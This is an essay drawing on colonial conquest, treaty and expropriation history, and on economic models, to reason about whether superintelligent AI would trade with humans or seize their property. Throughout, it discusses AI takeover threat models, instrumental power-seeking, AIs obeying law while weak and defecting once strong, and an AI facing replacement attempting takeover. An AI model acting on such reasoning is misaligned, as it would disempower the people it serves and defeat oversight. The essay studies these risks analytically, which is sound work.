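# What colonial trade and conquest suggest about relations between humans and stronger AI

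## The comparison between colonial history and advanced AI

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often compare a future in which machines are stronger than humans to past encounters between societies of unequal strength, above all the European conquests of the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries. They disagree about which of the weaker parties humans would come to resemble. Optimists point to princely houses such as Hyderabad's, which kept lands and titles throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left. Pessimists point to Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed nearly all of the Aboriginal population within a few decades, though descendants survive today. The British were the stronger party in both places, but only in the sense that they were more able to win a fight.

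The best-known pessimist text is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for the research group AI Impacts. He argued that small bands of Spaniards and Portuguese with modest advantages had conquered whole regions, and that a small AI might do the same. Carvalho (2025), at the University of Oxford, calls colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent for an extreme scenario in which AI concentrates the economy and human productivity collapses. Guive Assadi, by contrast, uses the colonial record in *The case for AI property rights* to argue that the strong seldom take everything. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

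### Why anyone compares AI with colonizers

The comparison begins with the claim that an AI might seek power as a means to its goals. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of an AI whose job is to clean a factory, which it will do better if it can amass supplies. Money, energy, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable AI might seek them without wanting them for themselves. This is instrumental power-seeking, and the literature often calls the underlying idea "instrumental convergence". The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticises the theorems that some researchers offer in support of this idea, summarises the argument built on it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. According to this argument, artificial agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power, and by doing so will disempower humanity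 and cause an existential catastrophe.

The argument does not depend on the AI hating anyone, and colonial history offers a parallel. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for AI dangers, describes how European states negotiated among themselves to divide Africa and treated its societies as raw material for their own plans.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended, either because they specified the goal badly or because training instilled a different one. In an AI takeover, AIs gain control over human affairs against humans' will, with or without a war. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It matters to the comparison because, on Assadi's reading, expropriation is most likely when a sharply separate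 and very powerful society suddenly encounters a weaker one. In a slow takeoff, humans and AIs would do business under the same laws for years before AIs became far more capable.

As of December 2026, no public system is a superintelligence in this sense. But AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. These companies also have stronger unreleased models, and their methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect.

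A capable AI that wanted power would not necessarily fight for it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) compares an AI's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best it can do without taking over. The choice depends on how much the AI would value taking over, how satisfied it would be otherwise, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how much the AI dislikes the things it would have to do along the way. Classic arguments for AI risk could pass over most of these factors because they assumed an AI so strong that it could take over with almost no effort or risk. Carlsmith's illustration comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. An AI would do this for such a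 small gain only if takeover were that easy and safe. In a later essay, Carlsmith nonetheless calls it worryingly plausible that a superintelligence would have this kind of power, especially after a fast takeoff.

Matthew Barnett, replying under Carlsmith's essay, argued that an AI might do very well without conquest. It could claim the right to its own labour, sell its services and, if it wanted paperclips, buy an enormous number of them. A war of conquest would use a lot of resources, would turn both humans and other AIs against the aggressor, and might fail. Erich Grunewald replied that early humans also suffered from violence and often fought one another, yet the Neanderthals still died out, largely through human activities.

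In response, Barnett accepts that a less capable population sometimes dies out beside a more capable one, but denies that this happens by default unless the stronger population shares the weaker one's values. Tasmania alone establishes the first claim, but establishing the second requires a count of cases and some reason to think those cases resemble the arrival of AI.

### A scale of outcomes

A plain choice between trade and conquest is too coarse for the historical record. The stronger party has treated the weaker in many ways, which run roughly from best to worst for the weaker side as follows. (Expropriation here means taking property without the owner's free consent or fair payment.)

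| Outcome | What happens to the weaker party | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary trade | It sells what it chooses and can refuse an offer | A beach ice-cream seller in the same economy as Amazon, Assadi's modern case |
| Unequal treaty | It signs under threat and grants one-sided privileges | Monopolies and concessions that Portuguese captains extracted along the coasts of Africa and Asia |
| Tribute | It goes on working its land and hands over part of the product | Chinese farmers whom the Mongols chose to tax, after considering turning their fields into pasture |
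| Indirect rule | Its existing rulers govern for the conqueror and keep some land, titles and powers | Hyderabad under the British |
| Partial dispossession | It loses much of its land and keeps the rest | President Jefferson's plan for the Cherokees |
| Total expropriation | It loses nearly everything it owns | The later removal of the Cherokees from their homeland to Oklahoma |
| Extermination | Nearly all of its people die | Tasmania |

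The ordering is rough, and slavery fits it badly because a conqueror can enslave people under several of these arrangements. Both camps can also draw examples from the same conquest. Hernán Cortés, the Spanish conqueror of Mexico, ruled the Aztec capital for a time through its captive emperor, then took the city with the help of native allies. Kokotajlo recounts that the Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and asserted control over the whole region. But the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, which Assadi cites as an example of restraint.

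Much of the disagreement comes from conflating "not exterminated" with "treated well", which are far apart on this scale. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast AXRP, Assadi said that conquest by a more advanced society does not typically lead to expropriation. Filan thought that it pretty often did. Assadi asked whether this meant total expropriation and genocide, which seemed quite rare. Filan was unsure about total expropriation and had been thinking of slavery, with the Romans in mind, so they were talking about different outcomes and can both be right.

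Later in the same conversation, Assadi called Jefferson's policy economically rational but declined to call it just. Jefferson wanted the Cherokees and other peoples to take up modern farming so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could acquire the rest through what Assadi described as a semi-coerced sale. If that is the restrained option, it offers only limited comfort to anyone who hopes that humans will keep most of what they own.

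Both sides of the argument cite British India. Assadi uses it as an example of moderation, because the British did not confiscate all property there. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses it as a warning, because a trading company with narrow commercial aims acquired an army, collected taxes and ended up governing large parts of the subcontinent. The two accounts are compatible, since Assadi's is about who owned property and the other is about who made the decisions. An AI takeover is defined by who makes the decisions. Evidence that conquerors spared the property of the conquered is therefore relevant to how likely humans are to be ruined or killed, but it is much weaker evidence that humans would stay in charge.

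A peaceful start doesn't guarantee a position near the top of the scale either. In the discussion with Barnett under Carlsmith's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt described AIs that gain power without violence but later decide that humans use too many resources. The AIs then reduce humans' rights by legal means and cull their numbers, leaving a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett considers lawful accumulation of wealth by AIs much better than violent takeover, and not very bad in itself. Their disagreement is partly moral, so colonial history can't settle it.

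### When conquest pays

A simple inequality captures the material side of the stronger party's choice. Conquest pays when

**R − C > T**

R is the value of what the conqueror can keep, minus what the fighting destroys. C is the cost of fighting and then ruling, including the risk of defeat. T is the stronger party's gain from continued trade. All three must cover the same period and use the same units.

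Suppose a trading company buys pepper from a small coastal kingdom and expects a profit of 7 million coins over twenty years. If it seized the pepper gardens, it could expect 10 million over the same period, allowing for trees that burn in the fighting and growers who run away. The war would cost 3 million and the garrison 1 million. Conquest would therefore bring in 10 − 4 = 6 million, which is less than the 7 million from trade, so the company keeps trading.

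Suppose better guns cut the cost of the war from 3 to 1. Conquest then yields 10 − 2 = 8, and the company gains by attacking. Imported labourers could have the same effect even if the war still cost 3. If the company no longer needed the local growers to stay, R might rise from 10 to 12, and conquest would yield 12 − 4 = 8.

The kingdom can still avoid war by offering the company a yearly tribute, or a forced discount on pepper, worth 1.5 over the twenty years. The company then gets 8.5 without fighting and has no reason to attack. The peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting make up what economists call the bargaining range, which shifts against the weaker party when conquest becomes cheaper. In this example, better guns turn voluntary trade into tribute without a war. So even if war would be wasteful, the peace may not be good for the weaker side.

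Each term has a counterpart in the debate over AI. *AGI & War* points out that people are today the most valuable factor of production, in reply to the argument that the powerful already find it better to trade with the powerless than to destroy them. An invader who kills or drives out the inhabitants therefore destroys much of the prize. If machines could do the work instead, R would fall less when humans were gone, and T would shrink because people would have little left to sell.

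The law also affects T. An AI that cannot own property or make a binding contract has little to gain from lawful trade, however useful humans might be to it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that existing law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose giving AIs basic contract and property rights to make trade worth more.

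C depends on the weaker side's willingness to retaliate as well as on its weapons. Thompson models a superintelligence that makes paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from humans. It gains most from unpunished theft, less from buying, and least from punished theft, so it buys if it expects humans to punish theft. But humans will punish theft only if doing so harms them less than accepting the loss. If their only available punishment is to cut off electricity that they also need, they may prefer to accept the loss. An AI that foresees this will steal. The result does not depend on the AI caring about human welfare, because Thompson assumes that it gives human welfare no weight.

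The inequality leaves out conscience, which can stop a party from taking something it could profitably take. Carlsmith's framework allows for this under the name "inhibition". The inequality also leaves out error. Assadi contends that the removal of the Cherokees under President Jackson left even the United States worse off, since it gave other peoples reason to distrust American offers and worsened the wars that followed. If so, the inequality describes what Jackson's government should have done in its own interest but fails to predict what it did. Rivals are missing too. Another trading company might defend the pepper kingdom or join in dividing it. The quantities in the inequality also change over time. A company that prefers to trade this year may have better guns in ten years, and a king who expects this has to decide whether to trust the company's promises or fight while he still can.

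## The optimists' case: fighting often cost more than trading

Economists have argued that strong parties bargain when force is expensive. Their most careful work on this claim concerns the settlement of the United States. English settlers arrived with royal charters to land that Native American tribes already held. For decades the settlers acquired much of it by treaty, but later they mostly fought for it. In *Raid or Trade*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain this change with tools that economists had developed to study lawsuits, where the parties also choose between settling and a costly fight.

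### The raid-or-trade model

Each side first decides whether to press its claim or drop it. If both press, they can negotiate a sale or fight, and each compares what it expects to gain by force with what it would lose by fighting. A war destroys lives and goods that a sale leaves intact. So if the two sides agree on their relative strength, some price will leave both better off than a war would, and negotiation is the default even when one side is much stronger.

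Suppose a valley is worth 100 to the settlers and 100 to the tribe that lives there, and a war would cost each side 10. If both think the settlers have a 70% chance of winning the whole valley, war is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the settlers and 30 − 10 = 20 to the tribe. Any division that gives the settlers between 60 and 80 is better than war for both. But if the settlers put their chance of winning at 90% and the tribe puts its own at 50%, the settlers will accept nothing below 80 and the tribe nothing below 40. Those demands total 120, more than the valley is worth, so they fight. If the war had cost each side 30, they would have settled despite the same misjudgment.

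The high cost of fighting therefore helps keep the peace, even between parties who misread each other, but it does much less to protect the weaker party's share. In the peaceful version of the example, the tribe ends up with at most 40 out of a valley that used to be entirely its own.

The model also depends on who pays for the fighting. The inequality R − C > T assumes that whoever decides on conquest bears its whole cost, C. A decision-maker who bears only a share s of that cost will attack when

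**R − sC > T**

The pepper company would gain 7 million from trade but only 6 million from conquest. If its home government pays the war's 3 million cost, the company gains 9 million from conquest, so it will attack, even though the company and the government together still gain only 6 million, less than the 7 million from trade.

On the American frontier, settlers who served in a militia left their farms and risked their lives, while a regular army spread the expense over distant taxpayers. Anderson and McChesney added that a standing army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare", a line quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. In a 1792 letter, Thomas Jefferson complained that a war fought to please a few intruders on Indian land could cost other Americans a thousand times the land's value in taxes. He thought it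 cheaper and more just to send troops against the intruders.

Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, explain why taxpayers would put up with this by restating the model with two groups, the beneficiaries of violence (B) and the whole population that shares its cost (N). When N is much larger than B, each beneficiary gains a lot and each taxpayer loses a little, often less than it would cost to organise against the war. The beneficiaries can therefore get their war even if the country as a whole loses. When N equals B, the people who want the land have to pay for the fighting themselves.

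### Treaties, battles and the standing army

Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles in each decade. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which passes on a newspaper summary of their findings, reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped.

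They think the turning point came when the United States established a standing army during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted a tribe's land mostly had to fight for it themselves, alone or in a local militia, which gave them good reason to look for a peaceful deal. Afterwards, they could lobby Washington to seize the land for them, and they chose violence more often because they no longer had to do the fighting.

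Battles did replace treaties, but the timing fits this explanation only loosely. *Raid or Trade*, another summary of the paper, from the International Center for Law & Economics, dates the end of the peaceful period to around 1830, well before the war with Mexico. The Independent Institute's article dates the switch from militias to a standing army to 1865. The federal government had also used large forces before the 1840s. A list of Indian wars on the website Access Genealogy gives 13,418 United States soldiers for the Creek wars of 1813, 1814 and 1837, and 41,122 for the Florida war of the 1830s. The federal government had also paid to remove the Cherokees by the 1840s.

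Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives had to fund agreements that only the Senate approved. The treaty count's fall to zero after that therefore reflects a dispute between the two chambers as well as a preference for fighting.

It's also unclear whether the army caused the violence or followed it. The Independent Institute's article points out that Anderson and McChesney do not ask why a standing army replaced the militias, and attributes the change to politically connected railway companies. The Institute's review of Anderson's later book on the subject criticizes his school of economics for assuming that the main problem in government is groups using it to enrich themselves.

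Settlers often arrived before the army. According to the National Park Service, travellers on the western trails crossed the supposedly permanent Indian frontier in the 1840s and demanded protection, and the army built forts along their routes. The Hoover Institution also notes that settlements generally came before forts, and that army officers usually blamed reckless settlers for massacres. In the 1860s, the army's duties included protecting Indian reservations from settlers (Welty 1938).

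So the balance of power had often begun to shift before the soldiers arrived, simply because so many settlers had come. This weakens the claim that the army started the change, but it doesn't rule out cost-shifting. Settlers who expect the army to rescue them can take risks they would otherwise avoid.

In *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (2022), Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier tested several explanations for fighting in the West between 1869 and 1890. They used recessions in Britain to isolate the effect of migration, since a British slump pushed people to emigrate for reasons unrelated to events on the frontier. Immigration combined with railway access raised the probability of a conflict by about 46%, while the size of the army had no significant effect. But a standing army was already available when their period began, and they counted only conflicts in which it took part.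 Their result therefore suggests that a somewhat larger army made little difference, though it can't show what would have happened without a standing army.

The government sometimes negotiated even when it had an army. Del Angel and colleagues describe how, in the war of 1866–68, the Sioux, Cheyenne and other tribes defeated American campaigns along the Bozeman Trail, a settlers' route through their reservations. The government then signed a treaty that gave the tribes complete control of those reservations, in part because new railways had made the trail unnecessary. As the model predicts, the stronger party negotiated once fighting had become expensive and the trail had lost value.

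### Two frontiers without a state

Better evidence for cost-shifting comes from a colony where settlers could not pass the costs of fighting on to others. From 1605, French settlers known as Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq, a Native American people, around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada. Candela and Geloso describe a colony with hardly any taxes or courts and no reliable military support. By the 1750s there were about 16,000 Acadians and fewer than 3,000 Mi'kmaq. The Acadians were well armed, and the wooded uplands where the Mi'kmaq hunted were good farmland. Yet the two peoples lived in peace for more than a century.

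In Quebec, by contrast, the whole French empire paid for a campaign against the Mohawks. The Crown sent a regiment of 1,200 men in 1665, when the colony had 3,215 inhabitants. The profits of trade cannot explain the contrast with Acadia, because regions with a much larger fur trade than Acadia's had frequent wars. The Acadians were later harmed by cost-shifting too. Neighbouring British colonists wanted their farms, and in 1755 British forces deported at least 7,000 Acadians. Massachusetts had pushed for the deportation, and London ended up paying for it despite having explicitly disapproved.

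This is one case, and an unusually favourable one. The Acadians could make new farmland by draining coastal marshes, so they had less to gain than most settlers from taking the uplands. Candela and Geloso also argue that the Acadians' military advantage was modest, because the Mi'kmaq moved quickly and knew the country better.

The American West also had places with almost no government, and many of them were violent. Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026), in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, collected records of violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. (This is Warren Anderson, not the Terry Anderson of the 1994 paper.) Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870. They used mine discoveries as a proxy for the early arrival of settlers, and found that small groups of settlers in counties with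 virtually no state capacity drove most of the conflicts and that the killing stopped when state institutions arrived.

This is the most serious challenge to the army explanation, because many of these settlers had little government behind them and were still violent. Governments paid for some of the killing, for example through scalp bounties in California, but these payments seem unlikely to account for the whole pattern. Allen and colleagues also found fewer deaths where the tribe had a strong hierarchy and military strength. That fits the more basic part of the 1994 model, in which people use force when it brings them little expense or risk. This can happen because somebody else pays for the fighting or because the victims are too weak to put up much resistance.

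A distant payer does not always encourage violence, either. Before 1867, London supplied the troops in colonial Canada and largely managed policy towards Native Americans, and Candela and Geloso report fewer and less intense conflicts there than in the United States over the same period. Violence increased after Canada became a country. They raise this only as a possibility for future research, but it fits the idea that a payer restrains force when it also decides whether to fight.

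### Were the treaties really trade?

Even where tribes signed treaties instead of fighting, they may have had little choice. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object that the earlier model includes only two options, free exchange or war. In their own model, the settlers first choose a level of violence, which can include threats and disruptive settlement as well as physical attacks. The tribe then chooses how much to resist. Finally, the settlers offer a price, and the tribe accepts it or goes to war.

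In this model, the settlers use violence before buying land to lower its price. They use more violence when the tribe would lose more by resisting, and less when the settlers themselves would lose more by fighting. In the valley example, if harassment raises the settlers' chance of winning from 70% to 85%, war is worth only 15 − 10 = 5 to the tribe, down from 20. The tribe may then sign away the valley for a payment worth 5. A historian who counts treaties and battles will record one treaty and no battle, and miss the harassment that lowered the payment.

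The model shows that such a strategy would make sense, but it does not measure how often settlers followed it. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo draw historical examples from Kades's *The dark side of efficiency* (2000), a legal history that treats American policy as a way to take Indian land at the lowest cost. Dense settlement next to a tribe's territory thinned out its game and spread disease, which weakened the tribe before any negotiation began. American law also prevented tribes from selling to private settlers or European powers, so they had only one buyer. Kades opens with Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that the Americans dispossessed the Indians "tranquilly, legally, philanthropically".

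In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres to the government for $1.41 million, according to the Independent Institute's article, which calls this a typical trade. That was about 6 cents an acre, when the government's minimum price for public land sold to settlers was $1.25. The government then failed to make the promised payments. After a crop failure in 1862 the Sioux were desperate for food and tried to take the land back by force. They lost, and the government hanged 38 of them.

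The treaty record is therefore decent evidence that the stronger party avoided wars that would do it too much harm, but poor evidence that the weaker party did well out of the peace. In the debate about AI, it supports optimism about human survival more than about how much humans would keep.

### The same argument applied to AI

The economist Garett Jones has made this argument about AI in a few tweets. Enormous differences in power already exist, and the powerful mostly trade with the powerless. If trade is so beneficial and war so costly, it isn't obvious why an even more powerful party would behave differently. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, for example, but occupying it would be very hard and would destroy much of what Mexicans produce, and the United States would lose an important trading partner.

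Jones's observation about the United States and Mexico depends on circumstances. In the 1840s the United States, already the stronger country, invaded Mexico and took California and much of what is now the American Southwest. That land was thinly populated, whereas most of Mexico's economic value today comes from its people. The main reply to Jones is that humans would lose that kind of value once machines could do their work.

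Barnett's argument that AIs would do better to earn wealth lawfully than to seize it depends less on humans staying productive. Barnett expects human labour to be worth little compared with that of advanced AI, and thinks AIs could easily defeat humans but that "there's almost no point in killing us, since we're not really a threat". Similarly, Barnett argues, Jeff Bezos has no reason to steal from a minimum-wage worker to protect his own power. Even planning a takeover would be dangerous, because someone might expose the plot, and exposure would become more likely as the plot involved more allies. Theft would also weaken the property rules that protect the AI's own wealth.

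Barnett makes an exception for an AI vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, other AIs included. Critics reply that AIs could obey the law while weak and break it once they could do so safely. Another objection is that Europeans in the sixteenth-century Americas could buy large tracts of land for small quantities of manufactured goods, yet often preferred conquest. Cost-shifting doesn't explain all of those conquests, because Cortés and Pizarro led largely private ventures, and they and their backers carried much of the risk. They attacked because the prize was huge and they thought they could win it.

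For AI, the 1994 model implies that the total losses from a conflict matter less than the share borne by whoever decides to use force. Barnett's argument assumes that an AI would have a lot to lose, which may not be true. An AI that its developers are about to replace has little more to lose if a takeover attempt fails. If an AI acted through other people's machines, the owners would pay for the damage. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property rights could help, because an AI that owns something can be made to pay, as long as humans can still enforce a judgment against it. The problem also applies to people. A government or company that fights with AI systems instead of its own citizens or staff would be in a similar position to settlers who could call on an army.

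Making the decision-maker bear the losses from fighting will restrain it only if those losses are large. Settlers on the mining frontier could kill members of weakly organised tribes at little risk to themselves, and a superintelligence that could easily disable human defences might think it worthwhile even if it bore all the losses itself. Barnett's argument is therefore most convincing for a period in which AIs can earn a lot through lawful work and would still risk a lot by fighting.

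## The optimists' case: conquerors usually left property in place

Optimists who expect the losses from fighting to deter an AI have little reason for confidence if the AI could win easily. Guive Assadi's argument for AI property rights partly addresses this case. Assadi argues that when the strong rob the weak, other owners become less confident that their own property is safe. Assadi thinks this would protect even humans who could neither fight back nor do useful work.

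Assadi starts with Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding the federal government's share. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and would easily beat them in a civil war. Affection for Alaskans is part of what holds them back, but Assadi thinks the main obstacle is that every other owner in America would start to wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing, so there would be less for anyone to buy, including those who took Alaska's property.

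Assadi's main evidence for this comes from Russia. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the effect of the policy alone. The Bolsheviks also attacked almost everyone's property at once, whereas AIs that robbed only humans would leave most workers' property alone, because by then most workers would be AIs. The Russian collapse is therefore weak evidence of how far confidence would fall in that case.

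### What conquered people kept

Conquerors also wanted a country that worked, which gave them a more immediate reason for restraint. Assadi argues that the Spanish ennobled the Aztec royal family because people already recognised its authority, and keeping it in place made Mexico easier to run.

Tlaxcala, a Nahuatl-speaking state east of the Aztec capital, did better than most. It joined Cortés against the Aztecs, and Assadi notes that it kept some of its land. Gibson observes in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* that Cortés and the other conquerors who wrote chronicles already described it as a region apart from the rest of the country. The Spanish exempted Tlaxcala from two practices that were usual elsewhere in central Mexico: building their own city over the native one, and dividing its people's labour and tribute among individual Spaniards.

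Tlaxcalans who later went north to settle the frontier for Spain bargained for more. According to Indigenous Mexico's *The Tlaxcalan Migrations to Northern Mexico*, they and their descendants were permanently made nobles and exempted from tribute, taxes and personal service. The Crown also promised not to grant land for cattle or horses within about 9 miles of their settlements. The burdens they were spared are a fair guide to what other native communities had to put up with.

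The Tlaxcalans had to defend these rights constantly. For centuries they reminded the Crown of their help in the conquest, according to the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture*, which displays a collection of royal concessions dated 1732–1808.

Ordinary people in central Mexico gained little from the titles of the emperor's heirs. Epidemics killed most of the native population in Tlaxcala and elsewhere during the sixteenth century, and many survivors owed labour and tribute to new masters. Native society survived, though. In *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, Marshall calls it a myth that the conquest destroyed native cultures within a generation.

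Hyderabad was an ally too. Its rulers, the Nizams, came under British protection by treaty in 1798 and paid for the British-led troops that enforced the treaty. They ruled until newly independent India sent in its army in 1948. Their peasants paid for both the court and the troops. Many also owed forced labour to local landlords, against whom they began a large revolt in 1946. The survival of a princely house is therefore poor evidence of how its subjects lived.

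Assadi credits an adviser, Yelü Chucai, with persuading the Mongols to tax the farmers of northern China instead of killing them to make pasture. Assadi takes the story from *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but historians usually trace it to Chinese accounts of Yelü Chucai's life, whose writers had reason to flatter him. The farmers who benefited had already survived an extremely destructive invasion. A few years later, over Yelü Chucai's objections, the Mongol court let a merchant bid for the right to collect the taxes, and the amount it demanded rose steeply.

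So conquerors did not usually take all the property of the people they conquered. Assadi treats Tasmania as a rare exception and the removal of the Cherokees as a costly mistake. But the people who kept their property in these cases were useful to the conqueror as soldiers, administrators or taxpayers. Assadi's argument depends on conquerors having also spared people who were of no use to them, and these cases don't show whether they did.

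The later history of India's princes is a closer parallel. When they gave up their states, the new government promised them annual payments in the constitution. It no longer needed the princes for much, and in 1971 it abolished the payments. Many princes kept palaces and other private wealth, and Indian property owners in general did not panic. A government could therefore break its promise to one small, idle group with tolerable consequences, though it stopped well short of taking everything they had.

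### Why AIs might protect owners who do no work

Assadi's claim about AI depends on secure property being a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to. Such an arrangement doesn't require affection or shared values. Many hunter-gatherers recognise little private property, and a skilled hunter who refuses to share may face ridicule, exile or murder. Assadi concludes that strong property rights come from the needs of large economies more than from human nature, so AIs with goals quite unlike ours could come to rely on them.

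In the world Assadi imagines, AIs earn wages, buy shares and land, and make contracts under the same law as everyone else. Humans no longer own AIs, but they still own land, companies and parts of the AI supply chain, and live off the income. Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will want to buy human labour, whereas Assadi's proposal has to work even if nobody wants to hire humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar case for giving AIs legal ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources they run on. These rights would protect AIs from one another as well as from humans.

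Daniel Filan's main objection is that AIs could go on respecting the property of every party that does some useful work and take only from those that do none. Assadi replies by imagining three grades of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. Grade A still has work after humans have none, but newer models will eventually take that work too, and A will then live off its savings as the humans do. If A helped to rob idle humans, it would set a precedent that others could later use against it.

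This reply holds only if each AI expects to become obsolete and cares what happens to it afterwards. Filan asked about a top grade of AI that would never become obsolete and did 60% of all the work. Assadi answered that the AIs doing the other 40% would fear for themselves and might strike or demand higher wages, which could make the robbery unprofitable. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option human conquerors never had. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck their own data centres first. As Filan said, it is an open question how well the strongest AIs could protect those machines.

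Humans already have some reason to follow Assadi's logic, but most don't. If mistreating less capable beings sets a dangerous example, people who expect powerful AI should worry about killing pigs. Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that few humans have ever thought about what AIs might learn from their conduct, and that pigs can't take part in a system of mutual rights. Both differences are real, but the example still suggests that a vague fear of being mistreated by stronger beings gives people little motive to treat weaker ones well.

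Another objection is that property law can protect nearly everyone and still exclude one group. The United States had working courts and a strong attachment to private property, yet slavery lasted there until 1865. The courts enforced it because the law counted enslaved people as property. Because slavery was based on race, white owners could be confident that they would not be next, and AIs could tell humans from AIs at least as easily as those owners could tell race. *on owning galaxies* makes this argument about AI. Countries often do better by respecting international law than by fighting, and AIs might respect one another's property for the same reason without extending the arrangement to humans. The post adds that a superintelligence could obey the letter of human law and still get people to sign everything away.

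Assadi doubts that AIs would line up against humans. Most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to war, and mixed coalitions of humans and AIs seem just as natural. Denying AIs any rights would make the division between humans and AIs more important. In Haiti, the new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804, after a successful slave revolt. Assadi also warns that the lines between groups can shift, citing Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who supported Hitler until the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry. But Nazi Germany robbed its Jewish citizens for years, and most other German property owners still trusted their own titles.

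The exclusion objection seems stronger than the one about usefulness, because the prospect of obsolescence doesn't answer it. A rule that protected all AIs, including obsolete ones, would keep an ageing AI just as safe as a rule that also protected humans, and it would let that AI take a share of the humans' property. Assadi can still argue that AIs would have to abandon a working system all at once and trust the new rule to last. That makes the change risky for them, though how risky depends on how well AIs can coordinate and how much of the world's property humans still own by then.

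Even if robbery were irrational for every AI, some might try it. Filan suggested that each might have, say, a 0.5% chance of taking something from humans, and that one successful theft would make further thefts more likely. If the chances were independent, a group of 139 such AIs would more likely than not include at least one thief. Assadi answers that other AIs might police the thief to protect the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

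### Assadi's own odds

Even Assadi, who is more optimistic than many writers on the subject, puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at about 5 to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

Much of the remaining risk comes from a fast takeoff. If a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group of them, rapidly outgrew the rest of the world economy, it would not depend on anyone else's willingness to work or invest. It could then seize property without being hurt by other owners' fear that theirs would be next. Assadi accepts that property rights can't help in this case, and that humans might have no good defence.

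Assadi gives a separate 5 to 10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. The estimate uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because better AIs then supply enough extra research to make the next improvement come sooner, and progress slows if r is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has exceeded 1 in recent years, but expects it to be lower in an explosion, when researchers could not add chips or collect much new data from outside.

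Assadi expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their skills are so uneven. When Assadi wrote this in 2025, leading models could beat almost all professional programmers at competition problems but struggled to book a flight. AI agents now handle day-long software tasks, so the period when humans and AIs both do the work may be shorter than the essay suggests.

Filan also asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answered that companies would build only AIs they could train to hand over much of their pay, which would give them a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan replied that a company that can do that can probably train its AI to be safe in other ways too, which makes property rights less necessary. Assadi agreed that property rights would be pointless if alignment were guaranteed forever, but argued that they matter because later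 generations may drift away from the values of the first. Assadi added that if alignment proves hard, letting AIs keep their wages would make building them unprofitable and so in effect pause development.

### Thompson's AI that taxes instead of stealing

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, also argues that the strong have selfish reasons for restraint, in this case the value of what humans produce. Thompson's revised paper, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), starts with the AI that buys zinc only if humans would really punish theft, then removes humanity's protections one at a time.

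Suppose no human government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories. If the local AI takes all the zinc, people will move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI may therefore prefer to skim, taking enough to profit but too little to drive people away. Let S be what it gains by taking everything once, T what it gains each year by skimming, and s the smaller amount it can take each year after people have left. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth S now plus δs/(1 − δ) later. The AI skims when

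**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims when δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and stealing is worth 190. At a δ of 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110.

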